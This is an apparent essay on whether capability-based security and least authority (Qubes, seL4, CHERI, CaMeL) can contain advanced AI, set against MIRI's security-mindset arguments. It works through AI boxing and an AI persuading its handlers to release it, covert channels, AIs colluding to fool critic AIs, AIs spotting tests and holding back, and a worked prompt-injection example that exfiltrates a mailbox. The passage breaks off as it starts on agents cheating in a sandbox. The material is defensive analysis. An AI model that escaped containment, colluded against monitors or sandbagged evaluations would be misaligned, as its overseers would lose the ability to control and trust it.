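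A critic in the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* thought this was wrong and that Coral seemed not to know about the trusted computing base. The critic's counterexample was Qubes, which isolates programs by running them in separate virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), so that someone can open email attachments in one and do their banking in another. A program called a hypervisor keeps the machines apart. The critic argued that designers therefore no longer need the whole operating system to be perfectly correct, "to a first approximation" just the hypervisor.

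The Qubes OS developers describe their aim similarly. According to *Security-critical code*, the system's trusted part has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, while Windows, Linux and Mac systems typically have tens of millions. At an invented rate of one serious hole per 10,000 lines, going from 30 million lines to 300,000 would reduce the number of holes from 3,000 to 30, but an attacker would still need only one.

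Somebody who knew little about Qubes but had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before he published it replied to the critic. This person thought that modularising a problem, separating trusted from untrusted parts and relying less on the untrusted ones sounded like "ordinary MIRI research practice". They gave the example of corrigibility, the goal of designing an AI that doesn't resist correction.

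That example doesn't support the reply. Corrigibility replaces the problem of giving an AI all the right goals with one that may be easier, which divides up the research but not the system. The same reply mentions Yudkowsky's hope that corrigibility might prove easy to train into an AI, but safety would then depend on the AI having learnt it. In Qubes, by contrast, the user's bank details stay safe from a malicious email attachment as long as the hypervisor works, whatever the attachment's author wanted.

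Other readers defended Coral with more success. One pointed out that a secure hypervisor doesn't make a whole system secure, any more than a secure kernel does. Another admired Qubes but thought it supported Coral's argument. Qubes's designers put isolation ahead of everything else, accepted slower graphics and a restricted interface, and documented these sacrifices before writing any code. Security experts led the project and never had to argue for their priorities. The critic agreed with that point. The admirer then offered Apple's phones as an exception, because they had become surprisingly secure even though, in the admirer's opinion, Apple usually puts the user interface ahead of security.

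The same admirer listed some limits of Qubes. Attackers sometimes break out of the hypervisor. Isolation also doesn't help if the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data, because the attacker is already in the compartment with that data.

Coral's rule correctly measures how much work a given design will take, but the critic was right that designers can choose a different design that takes far less. Suppose a system has 100 parts and each one interacts with all the others. Coral's rule then requires the builders to make all 100 robust. If they isolate the parts so that each interacts only with a small hypervisor, then protecting the bank details requires a robust hypervisor and a robust banking program, and the other 98 can be ordinary software. Coral doesn't mention this option. She recommends instead that builders keep their ambitions small, as the OpenBSD developers do, so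 that there is less code to review.

Eleven days after MIRI published the dialogue, Rutkowska (2017), a member of the Qubes project, presented *Security through Distrusting* at a security conference in London and described trust as harmful on one slide. Coral would have agreed with the slogan, but for the Qubes developers, distrusting a program meant isolating it to limit what it could reach.

### A "friendly part"

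In a separate thread on the LessWrong copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader expected that somebody would eventually build a hostile AI and connect it to the internet, whatever careful designers did. The reader argued that a person with the security mindset should stop assuming otherwise and work on making the world's critical computer systems simple enough to prove secure. The reader quoted Coral's remark that a system with no way to misbehave is safe from even the cleverest attacker, and wondered why nobody treated it as a plan.

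One answer was that AI has no "friendly part", just as an operating system has no "secure part", because both qualities lie deep in the architecture. This may well be true of AI, since nobody knows how to find a module in a trained system that holds its good intentions. But it is misleading about operating systems, because engineers had spent 45 years trying to give them a secure part, and Qubes publishes a list of what its secure part contains.

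Another person who replied agreed that nobody should count on hostile AI staying offline, and called this the standard view at MIRI. But they thought proofs about internet services would address only a small part of the danger, because other groups would keep discovering how to build such an AI. More secure computers don't stop an AI from persuading people or using powers its owners deliberately gave it. They do remove some of the easiest routes of attack, and the reader was right that engineers could start building them without knowing how to align an AI.

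### A poor market for strong systems

Buyers mostly didn't pay for secure architecture, even if it works better than patching. Schell told Muehlhauser that Multics offered security as a main selling point decades before most companies needed it, and that the investment was "not particularly well-rewarded". Intel then put similar rings and memory protection into its processors, at a time when it had few transistors to spare, but hardly any operating system made full use of these features. Schell was the architect of one exception, a small company's security kernel called GEMSOS.

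Schell blames short-sighted executives and people who profit from weak systems. Companies earn billions of dollars cleaning up after flaws in consumer products. He had heard that aerospace contractors discouraged reusable secure components because they made money by solving the same problem again for each customer. Intelligence agencies exploit holes in other people's systems, so they may not want everyone to close them. He also cites a company that cancelled a highly secure virtual machine monitor, the kind of program Qubes relies on, partly because US export controls would have cost it sales.

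Schell was selling such systems, so he had a reason to blame something other than the product. Fisher and Morrisett gave a simpler explanation. Fisher pointed out that security earns nothing beyond ensuring that a product works as it should, so companies treat it as a cost. Morrisett called security "at best a secondary consideration" for almost all systems. He would have liked to throw the old code away and start again, but Windows XP alone had more than 50 million lines. He wanted tools that give some protection for a little effort and more for more effort, such as programs that search existing code for likely errors.

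A former fraud-prevention consultant, commenting under the second dialogue, doubted that lax security was a mistake. Thieves already know most people's credit card details, the consultant wrote, but banks refund the losses, which are a tiny share of their costs. The consultant argued that if security experts were right about the danger, the financial system should be about to collapse. Another reader was more worried, because a small hole might unexpectedly grow into a large one, and people with no incentive to worry are poor judges of that risk.

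Patching has also improved since the 1960s. Grosse (2019), in *Security at Extreme Scales*, describes a very complex system that people inside and outside Google constantly tested. As far as he knew, attackers had taken almost no data through its infrastructure in recent years, though they did trick users out of their passwords. He credits reviewers and friendly attackers who competed to find flaws, engineers who rushed to repair them and tried to remove the root causes, and a good deal of luck. Two readers of the dialogue similarly suggested offering a cash prize to anyone who could break Amber's drones. A third warned that companies often refuse to pay for flaws that seem unimportant to whoever is in charge.

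Grosse's account conflicts with the idea that patching always fails. But his engineers also treated each hole as evidence of a deeper fault, as Coral recommends, and they could survive and learn from the damage a flaw caused. The consultant's bank is in the same position. Patching works well when defenders find most holes before attackers do and can recover from the ones they miss. MIRI's writers were worried about a failure that nobody could recover from, so the success of patching at banks and Google is little evidence that it would work in that case.

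### seL4 and CHERI

Strong architecture has done better in recent years than one might expect from Schell's history. In her interview, Fisher named the seL4 kernel as one of the first real successes in proving programs correct. The kernel has roughly ten thousand lines of code, which is small even compared with the trusted part of Qubes. By 2025 companies had put it into some vehicles and defence equipment.

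CHERI, the project behind the CheriBSD system in the Aarhus slides, builds capabilities into the processor. Neumann, one of its leaders, traces CHERI back through his secure operating system of the 1970s to Multics. A CHERI pointer carries the limits of the object it refers to, the permitted uses, and a tag that software can't forge. A program can copy a pointer or restrict it, but can't give the copy more rights than the original. CHERI also requires a program to specify which authority it is using for a request, which Neumann says deals with confused-deputy attacks.

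Customers had to abandon their existing software to use earlier capability systems. CHERI lets what Neumann calls "crapware" run safely beside trustworthy programs, which he considers a huge difference. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, produced an experimental CHERI chip called Morello, and in 2024 companies and universities formed the CHERI Alliance to bring the technology to market. Ordinary laptops and phones in 2026 still run on large conventional kernels, and their makers still send out patches every month.

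### What can engineers add later?

MIRI's writers read much of this culture correctly. Security engineers have distrusted patches as the basis of a system's safety since the 1960s. They also mostly agree with Coral that security can't be added as an afterthought. When Pierce polled friends in his field for Muehlhauser, most thought it basically impossible to make a complex system really secure after building it.

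Pierce had learned why from helping to write Unison, a program that keeps two copies of a set of files the same. Its developers decided beforehand that every file must always be either fully updated or untouched, even if the power failed halfway through an update. Many parts of the code needed extra steps to guarantee this, often for subtle reasons. Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to find all those places later.

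A few of his friends did offer counterexamples, including SELinux, which adds strict access rules to the Linux operating system. It does nothing about flaws in the Linux kernel, but Pierce had heard that it can protect web services very well. It limits what an attacker gains by taking over a web service, without making the service itself more correct. Qubes does the same for ordinary desktop programs, and Fisher's monitor would do the same for an autopilot that nobody can verify.

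Security engineers can seldom make a finished program trustworthy, but they can often limit what an untrustworthy one can do. MIRI's writers took up only the part about trustworthiness and applied it to the AI itself, because they expected an AI that would rewrite its own code and help run its own safeguards. Such an AI is part of the trusted computing base, and nothing outside it can make up for its flaws. An AI that works through a few connections controlled by other software is more like a program in a Qubes compartment. Designers can choose which kind of AI to make, at least while they are still building it.

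## Can limits on authority restrain a system more capable than its designers?

Qubes and seL4 confine programs that people wrote and others can study. MIRI's writers were worried about an AI that would understand its surroundings better than the people who built them. If an ordinary program fails to escape its compartment, that is weak evidence that such an AI would fail too.

Mark Miller, whose thesis separated permission from authority, considers this case in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper he wrote with Peterson and Duettmann for the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with future technologies. The paper argues that formal security doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

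### Walls that don't depend on the attacker

The claim sounds rash, but it follows from what a proof about software covers. Take a kernel with a proof that no program can open a file without a capability for it. The proof has the form

∀ program: without the capability, the program can't open the file.

The proof covers every sequence of requests that any program could make, including sequences nobody has thought of. Greater intelligence can therefore help a program get around the limits only if one of the proof's assumptions is false.

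An AI can get through a boundary only if the boundary has a flaw it can use, which limits how much intelligence can help. Let *f* be the chance that such a flaw exists, and *s* the chance that the AI finds it if it does. The AI then gets through with probability *f* × *s*. A more capable AI has a higher *s*, but *s* can't go above 1. If *f* is 5%, even an AI that overlooks nothing has only a 5% chance of getting through. For a large conventional operating system, *f* is close to 100%, so the AI's chance of getting through is close to *s*. An AI's cleverness is therefore a strong argument against relying on such a system, but a weaker one against relying on a small verified kernel, where *f* is lower.

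Enough force will break any physical wall, so a stronger attacker always has an advantage. Software, by contrast, can have strong boundaries with little overhead. A modern processor keeps programs out of each other's memory with almost no overhead, and extra effort doesn't help a program if nothing in the machine will grant its request. Most software is still insecure because people build it from many parts that have to work together, and they open holes in the boundaries so that the parts can interact.

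Least authority limits the access each part of a system has, and designers can apply it at several scales at once. Suppose a company gives each department access to a fifth of its files, each program in the department a fifth of those, and each component of the program a fifth of those again. One faulty component can then damage 1/125 of the files, or 0.8%. Designers can't divide access further inside an old program that nobody can take apart, so a flaw anywhere in it exposes everything the program can access.

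Peterson and colleagues focus less on confining one AI than on securing the rest of the world's computers. Even if the first AGI were perfectly confined, they expect that knowledge of how to build one would spread fast and that somebody would release one. What it could take over would then depend on how secure other systems were. They want those systems rebuilt beforehand using capability-based security, and they call new software for the American electricity grid by far their most urgent recommendation.

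They don't expect this to be easy. Most of the methods date from the 1960s and 1970s, but software worth trillions of dollars runs on foundations that nobody can make secure. They think a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread. So they propose growing new systems inside the old ones, as personal computers grew up beside mainframes. They also compare this approach to building codes that require owners to strengthen a house against earthquakes when they renovate it, which gradually makes a city safer without demolishing it.

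They also concede, as Pierce did, that a proof about software depends on the hardware. A trap door added to the processor at the factory would defeat seL4. They describe a kind of chip in which a manufacturer could hardly hide a trap door, but it would be at least ten times slower, which they consider unrealistic for general use. So *f* isn't zero, and nobody knows how to make it zero at a price buyers would pay.

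### Many systems checking one another

Peterson and colleagues treat least authority as one of six things anyone can do when asking a person or a program to carry out a task: choose whom to ask, inspect how it works, limit what it may do, explain the request, reward cooperation, and watch the results. A well-designed reward, for example, can take account of whether the agent would gain by misbehaving, which a limit on access does not. Each of the six can be broken on its own, but Peterson and colleagues hope to combine them into something much stronger than any one of them.

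On the largest scale, Peterson and colleagues would stop searching for one AI with the right goal and work instead toward a world of many AIs with different goals, none of which could dominate the others. Their model is the United States Constitution. Its framers expected officials to want things that society didn't, so they deliberately set institutions against one another. They wanted to avoid tyranny rather than to design the best possible government, and Peterson and colleagues recommend the same modest aim for AI.

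In their view, civilization is already a superintelligence. People, companies and programs make requests of one another, mostly voluntarily, and the result serves human interests tolerably well even though nobody wrote those interests down. The proposal's main attraction is that nobody would have to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have argued about for thousands of years, before the first AGI is ready.

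Peterson and colleagues use this to argue against Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. They say that if people can control the first AGI well enough to give it the right top-level goal, people can instead use that control to spread the technology among many parties. But the two tasks may need different kinds of control. A company might know how to distribute copies of an AI without knowing how to give them a reliable goal, and then all the copies would have the same fault. Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a sudden rise by one AI is more likely than a gradual one. This makes their proposal harder to carry out, since a balance of power needs several AIs of similar strength.

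The science-fiction writer David Brin has long held a similar view, and Brin (2026) still wants AIs diverse enough to hold each other accountable. He suggests that the AIs might choose this themselves after seeing an empty universe and inferring that civilizations with a single centre of power stagnate. That inference is not a sound basis for a safety plan, but the rest of his proposal doesn't depend on it.

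### Would the AIs cooperate?

MIRI's writers answer that sufficiently capable AIs may cooperate with one another and leave people out. Arbital's "AI safety mindset" refers to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without talking, whether to cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Betrayal earns more points whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 each.

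A scheme that sets AIs against each other relies on the AIs getting stuck like this. But programs can sometimes read each other's code. A program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other will too can get 3 with a partner of the same kind, and a traitor can't exploit it. Researchers have worked this out formally, which is why Arbital says superintelligences "probably can manage to coordinate". It criticizes people who propose such schemes for imagining that the AIs will give up instead of looking for ways the AIs might defeat them.

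Yudkowsky made the point more concretely in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with people, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also imagines one AI checking another's designs, where the designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, which would leave both better off than if the checker had reported it.

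Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) compares the two positions from outside both camps. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot join that discussion. Voluntary exchange has made most people better off, but this is a weak reason to expect AIs to extend it to beings with much less to offer.

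Peterson and colleagues see part of this problem. They expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic value, so they propose giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, which would give people something to trade. But the shares would have value only as long as the AIs respected property, and Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences might agree among themselves not to respect it.

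His reply is strongest for AIs far beyond human ability. MIRI's list excludes human-level minds from the kind of commitment the staples AI makes. Bayesian Investor also doubts that AIs at roughly human level would cooperate so closely, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding one another and designers will probably put less weight on that skill. It is hard to predict how long this would last. Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version that needs no special commitment, in which the design contains something that a superhuman checker can read but its human overseers can't.

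Designers could try to make cooperation harder. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose ideas Bayesian Investor summarises, suggests five practices:

- Have several different systems propose answers.
- Have several different critics examine the answers, so that any one of them could expose a deception.
- Give proposers and critics independent or opposing aims.
- Use fixed copies without memory, so that a system can't build up an understanding with its partners over many decisions.
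- Tell each system only what its task requires.

The last of these applies the principle of least authority to information. Bayesian Investor thinks the drawbacks are bearable, but doubts that a typical software developer would accept them without being pushed. The blogger sees a 50% chance that these practices would give people enough time to find something more stable with the AIs' help.

The value of extra critics depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their failures are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%. If there is a 30% chance that they all cooperate with the proposer, the figure becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.00032, or just over 30%, and adding a sixth critic would barely lower it. Coral's seven keys on one disk have the same weakness. Critics can also fail together without cooperating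 if their makers trained them in similar ways. Bayesian Investor calls it wildly optimistic to expect AIs' mistakes to be mostly uncorrelated.

Limiting what AIs can access holds up better against collusion than having them review each other's work. Suppose one AI writes a company's software, another reviews it and a third installs it. If they cooperate, the review is worthless and they can install anything. But if none of them holds a capability for the company's bank account, and they can't use the capabilities they have to get one, they can't open the account even by cooperating. A designer who fears collusion can check whether the AIs' combined capabilities would be enough to cause a disaster. Often they will be, and then the designer has to divide the capabilities differently or withhold some altogether.

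### Authority that runs through people

The most general argument against relying on limits is that an AI can't be both fully confined and useful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that somebody could confine an AI by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them, but says such an AI would be useless. As with Arbital's boxed AI, any channel that can carry a cure for cancer can also carry something harmful.

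They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, called Alice. If Alice builds what it describes, the AI can act physically through her. Like the adviser in Viliam Bur's story, the AI has permission only to send text, but it has authority over whatever its reader does as a result.

One danger is that the AI manipulates its handlers. Bostrom had warned that an AI with only a text connection might persuade them to release it. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but they don't find such gullibility plausible and suggest experiments to measure it. Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat with a volunteer gatekeeper, who had promised to pay $20 if the AI got out. The volunteer let him out and paid. One conversation with $20 at stake is weak evidence about trained staff with much more to lose, and it doesn't show what a superintelligence could do.

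Yudkowsky concludes that boxes can work only for relatively weak AGIs, since "the human operators are not secure systems". His main reason is that nobody understands human minds well. In MIRI's 2022 list he grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, but he expects it to win in a domain as complicated as human psychology, by methods that people wouldn't understand even while watching them. Similarly, a thirteenth-century engineer could study the complete plans of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew at the time.

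The other danger would remain even if Alice couldn't be manipulated. She asked for the technology because people couldn't invent it themselves, so she will almost certainly have to take steps she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky argues that if a plan depends on facts that only the AI has worked out, people can't use their own knowledge to trace all the plan's effects.

The objection that people can't check a more capable system's work applies only to results that are as hard to check as to find, and many are easier to check. Finding the two large prime factors of a number may take a computer longer than a lifetime, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky thinks that no output powerful enough to save the world can be safely checked. Someone who wants an AI to fix a payroll program can accept that and still find a limited system useful.

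### Flaws and covert channels

Even sound access rules leave covert channels, such as timing, through which information can leak. Jonathan Millen, who studied these channels for decades at the MITRE Corporation, told MIRI that we might never know when somebody first used one to steal secrets. The thief takes only a copy, so the owner may notice nothing, and victims who do notice prefer not to talk about it. Millen's only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was a workshop remark by Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the US government's computer security centre, who said there had been some but would not elaborate.

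Formal definitions usually count a leak of even a fraction of a bit as a failure. Millen is more concerned with whether a channel can stay open and carry a large amount of data. A channel that carries one bit a second can leak a 256-bit secret key in a little over four minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte. Slowing a channel down may therefore protect a huge file but not a key. A designer who follows the principle of least authority would keep the key off the machine.

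A covert channel also needs a receiver. For an AI that wants to send something out, the receiver might be an accomplice or a careless program. For AIs that are supposed to check one another, it might be the other AI, which is another reason to doubt schemes that depend on keeping them from cooperating. But leaked information doesn't always give the receiver access. If knowing a password is enough to open a file, a leaked password does. If the file opens only for a capability that the kernel keeps unforgeable, the receiver can't open it even after learning everything about the capability.

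Ordinary flaws probably matter more. Millen distrusts security that relies on access control software, and he is suspicious of the hardware too. Some computers contain a chip that can check the system software at startup, but the check confirms only that the software is genuine, not that it is correct. He calls complexity the enemy of security, and simple arithmetic supports him. If a boundary depends on ten assumptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, there is a 10% chance that at least one is false. With a hundred such assumptions, the chance is 63%. Not every false assumption gives an attacker a way through, so these figures are upper limits on *f*.

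Flaws in the programs above a sound base can be expensive too. Peterson and colleagues describe The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs for their users. Ethereum worked as its designers intended, but the fund's program had a known bug, and thieves used it to remove about $60 million worth of currency. The thieves broke no rule that the network enforced. (Its community later changed the software to undo the theft.)

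Millen summed up the main requirement for a secure system as not letting the enemy program the computer that holds your data. He was talking about human attackers, but if an AI has hostile goals, the enemy is already running on the machine because the owners put it there. MIRI's writers could cite Millen's requirement to support their order of priorities. A defender of limits would answer that the owners could keep the data on a different machine.

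Both sides need to estimate how likely the AI is to get out, and Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains why this is hard. An agent is uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their heads. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't list its possible strategies on the board, but knows that it won't tip the board over. A capability system tries to limit the AI in a similar way, by giving it a complete list of the ways it can affect the outside. The estimate is good if the real machine matches that list, but the designers can't be sure that it does when the AI knows more physics and psychology than they do.

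### A prover, a coding agent and an adviser

How far a system's authority exceeds its permissions depends heavily on its job. The safest useful system in this literature is the theorem prover in Arbital's discussion of boxed AI. A checker tests each proof, and users learn only whether it is valid. In *Relevant limited AI*, the checker also discards each proof, and the AI doesn't know the checker's exact code. Least authority works almost perfectly here, since little danger remains apart from a flaw in the checker or the box.

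Still, nobody knows how to use the results to prevent a catastrophe. Declaring that everyone should build only provers wouldn't help either, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to keep to that indefinitely. *Relevant limited AI* therefore leaves open the problem of finding a task that matters and that a much safer, limited AI could do.

Others are more hopeful. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, proposes giving a boxed AI problems that people can specify mathematically, and checking its answers through interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the prover. Sarma (2017) treats today's computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics and expects stronger ones to become components of larger AI systems. Such components could be valuable even if they don't save the world. But a more useful prover also has more authority. If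 it supplies a whole program and a proof that the program meets its specification, people will run the program, even though the proof doesn't cover anything the specification left out.

A coding agent that works in one repository, the folder that holds a project's source code, is an intermediate case. Suppose it can only change the files there and run tests on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. Least authority then limits the direct damage to that project, which the owners can restore from a backup.

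A coding agent's authority extends beyond its repository, because somebody will eventually run what it wrote. If a bank installs the code on a server that can move money, the agent may be able to move money through that code. A reviewer can read the code first, which Alice could not do with an alien technology, but a clever enough author may hide something in it. The remedy is to apply least authority again to the finished program. A bank's report generator needs to read some accounts and write a report, so it should run without any right to make payments. Limits can help the owners of a coding agent a great deal, provided the limits also apply wherever its code runs.

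A system that advises a government needs almost no permissions, because it only reads questions and writes answers. But if ministers follow its advice, its authority extends to whatever they can do with taxes, police and soldiers, and no access rule separates good advice from bad. Designers could still restrict the system to one subject and withhold secrets that the question doesn't require, and a separate group could answer the same question without seeing the system's reply. These measures help somewhat, but the harmful answer in Viliam Bur's story would have passed the access limits.

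In this case, the restraints on the ministers matter most. A government that needs a vote in parliament to go to war, and a court's approval to imprison somebody, gives any adviser less authority than a dictatorship does. Peterson and colleagues' comparison with constitutions fits this example better than the other two. But ministers will sometimes have enough lawful power to cause a disaster, and then much depends on what the adviser is trying to achieve.

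### What the limits are worth

A simple model shows what each remedy contributes. Let *m* be the chance that an AI has bad goals, and *b* the chance that an AI with bad goals exceeds the authority its designers meant to grant. If it does, the loss is *T*. If it stays within the grant, it does what harm it can there, and the loss is *G*. With good goals there is no loss. The expected loss is then

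*m*[*bT* + (1 − *b*)*G*].

Suppose *m* is 20%, *T* is 100 and *G* is 1. These numbers and the values of *b* in the table are invented.

| Limits on authority | *b* | Expected loss if *m* = 20% | Expected loss if *m* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 10 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Weak | 95% | 19.01 | 9.51 |

Halving the chance of bad goals halves the loss in every row, and strong limits divide it by about nine in either column. These effects multiply, so each remedy still helps when the other is in place. A designer who does both cuts the loss from 20 to 1.09, a factor of about 18.

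Strong limits and a lower *m* make each other less urgent. Halving *m* from 20% to 10% saves 10 units without limits, but only 1.09 with strong limits already in place. Likewise, strong limits save 17.82 units if *m* is 20% and half as much if it is 10%. This matters when a designer with a fixed budget has to decide what to do next.

The two camps disagree mostly about *b*. If strong limits can bring it down to 10%, they do as much good as an alignment method that cut the chance of bad goals from 20% to about 2%, and nobody has such a method. If *b* stays at 95% because a superintelligence gets around nearly every limit, the same limits do only as much good as cutting that chance from 20% to 19%. Peterson and colleagues write as though the lower figure were achievable, and Yudkowsky writes as though *b* would be near 100% for any system powerful enough to matter, but neither side derives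 a figure.

This may explain a contrast that puzzled Bayesian Investor. Yudkowsky demands a far higher standard of safety than Foresight's writers, who accept roughly the risks that earlier generations lived with. Yet they are eager for an ideal solution to computer security soon, while he seems resigned to leaving the problem for AGIs to sort out. If he expects *b* to stay near 100% whatever engineers do, he has little reason to want them to spend years on computer security.

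If someone shows that *b* is 10%, he can also answer that a 20% chance of bad goals still leaves a 2% chance of total loss. If *T* stands for everybody's death, most people would refuse that bet, even though 2% is much lower than 20%. The answer is fair, but it is a reason to work on both remedies, since dropping the limits would raise the chance from 2% back to 20%.

For the government adviser, the argument is less about *b* than about *G*. Advice that leads to a war is within the grant, because giving advice is the adviser's job. With the same *m* and *T*, some invented values for the three systems show the difference:

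| System | *b* | *G* | Expected loss | Reduction from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover with a small checker | 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 99% |
| Coding agent in one repository | 10% | 1 | 2.18 | 89% |
| Adviser to a government | 10% | 60 | 12.8 | 36% |

Even a perfect boundary would leave the adviser with an expected loss of 12, which is *m* × *G*. Enforcement reduces *b*, and a narrower grant reduces *G*. A designer who can do neither can only try to reduce *m*.

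### When the two chances move together

So far the model treats *m* and *b* as quantities that designers can adjust separately. In practice they affect each other, sometimes in the designers' favour. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) surveys ways to build a container for testing an AGI before anybody uses it. It notes that the tests themselves may be dangerous, because some goals would give an AGI reason to tamper with the tests, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something harmful. Without a container, designers might not dare to look for bad goals. If tests inside one reduced *m* from 20% to 10%, the limits would deserve credit for that reduction too, and so for the whole fall from 20 to 1.09.

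Limits can also make people careless. Designers who trust them may put an AI to work that they would otherwise have studied for another year. With strong limits, this carelessness can't cancel the benefit, since the expected loss would be 10.9 even if every AI had bad goals. With weak limits it easily could, since an increase in *m* from 20% to just over 21% would be enough. Designers should therefore be most afraid of limits that look strong but aren't, and MIRI's writers are right to warn about those.

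A more capable AI may raise both *b*, because it is better at finding flaws, and *m*, because it may be better at hiding bad goals from the people who test it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with *m* at 10% and *b* at 5%, or strong, with *m* at 30% and *b* at 95%. Putting the averages, 20% and 50%, into the model gives an expected loss of 10.1. Calculating the two cases separately gives 0.6 for the weak AI and 28.5 for the strong one, an average of 14.6. Using the averages would therefore underestimate the loss by nearly a third and hide the fact that almost all of it comes from the strong AI.

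In that example, limits work very well against the weak AI and very poorly against the strong one, so the designers' best protection is to know which they have. They can't measure *b* for a superintelligence before it exists, but they can measure it for their current systems and again for each more capable system before giving it a larger grant of authority. That plan fails if ability jumps far between measurements, or if an AI can recognise a test and hold back, and MIRI's 2022 list predicts both.

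## What has experience with AI agents shown about the two lessons?

By 2025, AI developers were giving language models tools such as web browsers, email accounts and command lines, and letting the models choose their own next steps. Developers call such a model an agent. Agents provide practical evidence on whether it helps more to get an AI's goals right or to limit its authority, but two threats need separate treatment. An attacker can mislead an agent with the right goals by planting instructions in something it will read. Even without an attacker, an agent can pursue a goal its designers never wanted.

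### Agents that read hostile text

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, so it may mistake instructions in the email for the user's. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in Bob's latest email, and an attacker has sent the user a message that tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox. If the agent obeys, it uses its permission to send email for the attacker's purpose, which makes it a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

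Developers can train a model to resist such messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts that approach with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which leaves the model as it is and controls what happens around it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A later extension, *CaMeLoT* (2026), describes the parts of the design. With the contract, they would work like this:

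1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and writes a plan in the form of a short program: find Bob's latest email, extract the address, send the contract there.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, a quarantined model reads the email. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
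4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a small function called a policy checks the request and the labels on its contents, and allows or refuses it.

The attacker's message can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the message, but it can still change a value the plan uses. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the system will try to send the contract to the attacker. The policy can then block this, because the contract's label doesn't list the attacker as a reader. It would also block a legitimate request to send Bob the contract if somebody had forgotten to list him.

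CaMeL's interpreter does the job of the Anderson panel's reference monitor, and CaMeL's labels resemble the ones SAFE's hardware attached to data. The labels travel with a piece of data and restrict where it can go, whereas Hardy's capabilities carry a right to use something. CaMeL still follows Miller's advice to limit authority rather than permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a system simply permits email, a planted instruction can get secrets out in a plausible-looking message.

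Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The defence therefore reduces the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this kind of penalty comparatively modest, but Peterson and colleagues expected even a 3% penalty to keep a security mechanism from being widely adopted.

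*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three lighter defences. One chooses the agent's tools before it reads any data. Another marks the untrusted text, and the third repeats the user's request after it; both of these still depend on the model to draw the right conclusion. Against this threat, limiting the agent's authority has a clear advantage over asking the model to be careful. The paper predicts that the drawbacks of such limits will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

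Researchers have since extended the design. CaMeL applies its policies while the plan is running. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it starts and adds rules about the order of events, such as requiring a manager's approval before any payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with teams of agents, where an instruction planted in a database that one agent reads may reach another through their messages.

None of this protects a user who believes what the agent reports. A hostile email can still make the agent's summary false, and the user may act on that summary, as the patient did in Viliam Bur's story. CaMeL also depends on the privileged model to write a plan that serves the user. If that model had an aim of its own, the policies would limit what a bad plan could do but wouldn't make the plan serve the user.

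### Agents that cheated on a test

Evidence about agents with the wrong aims comes largely from accidents at two companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each task required an agent to exploit a known weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. OpenAI had left out safeguards it uses for customers in order to measure the models' full ability.

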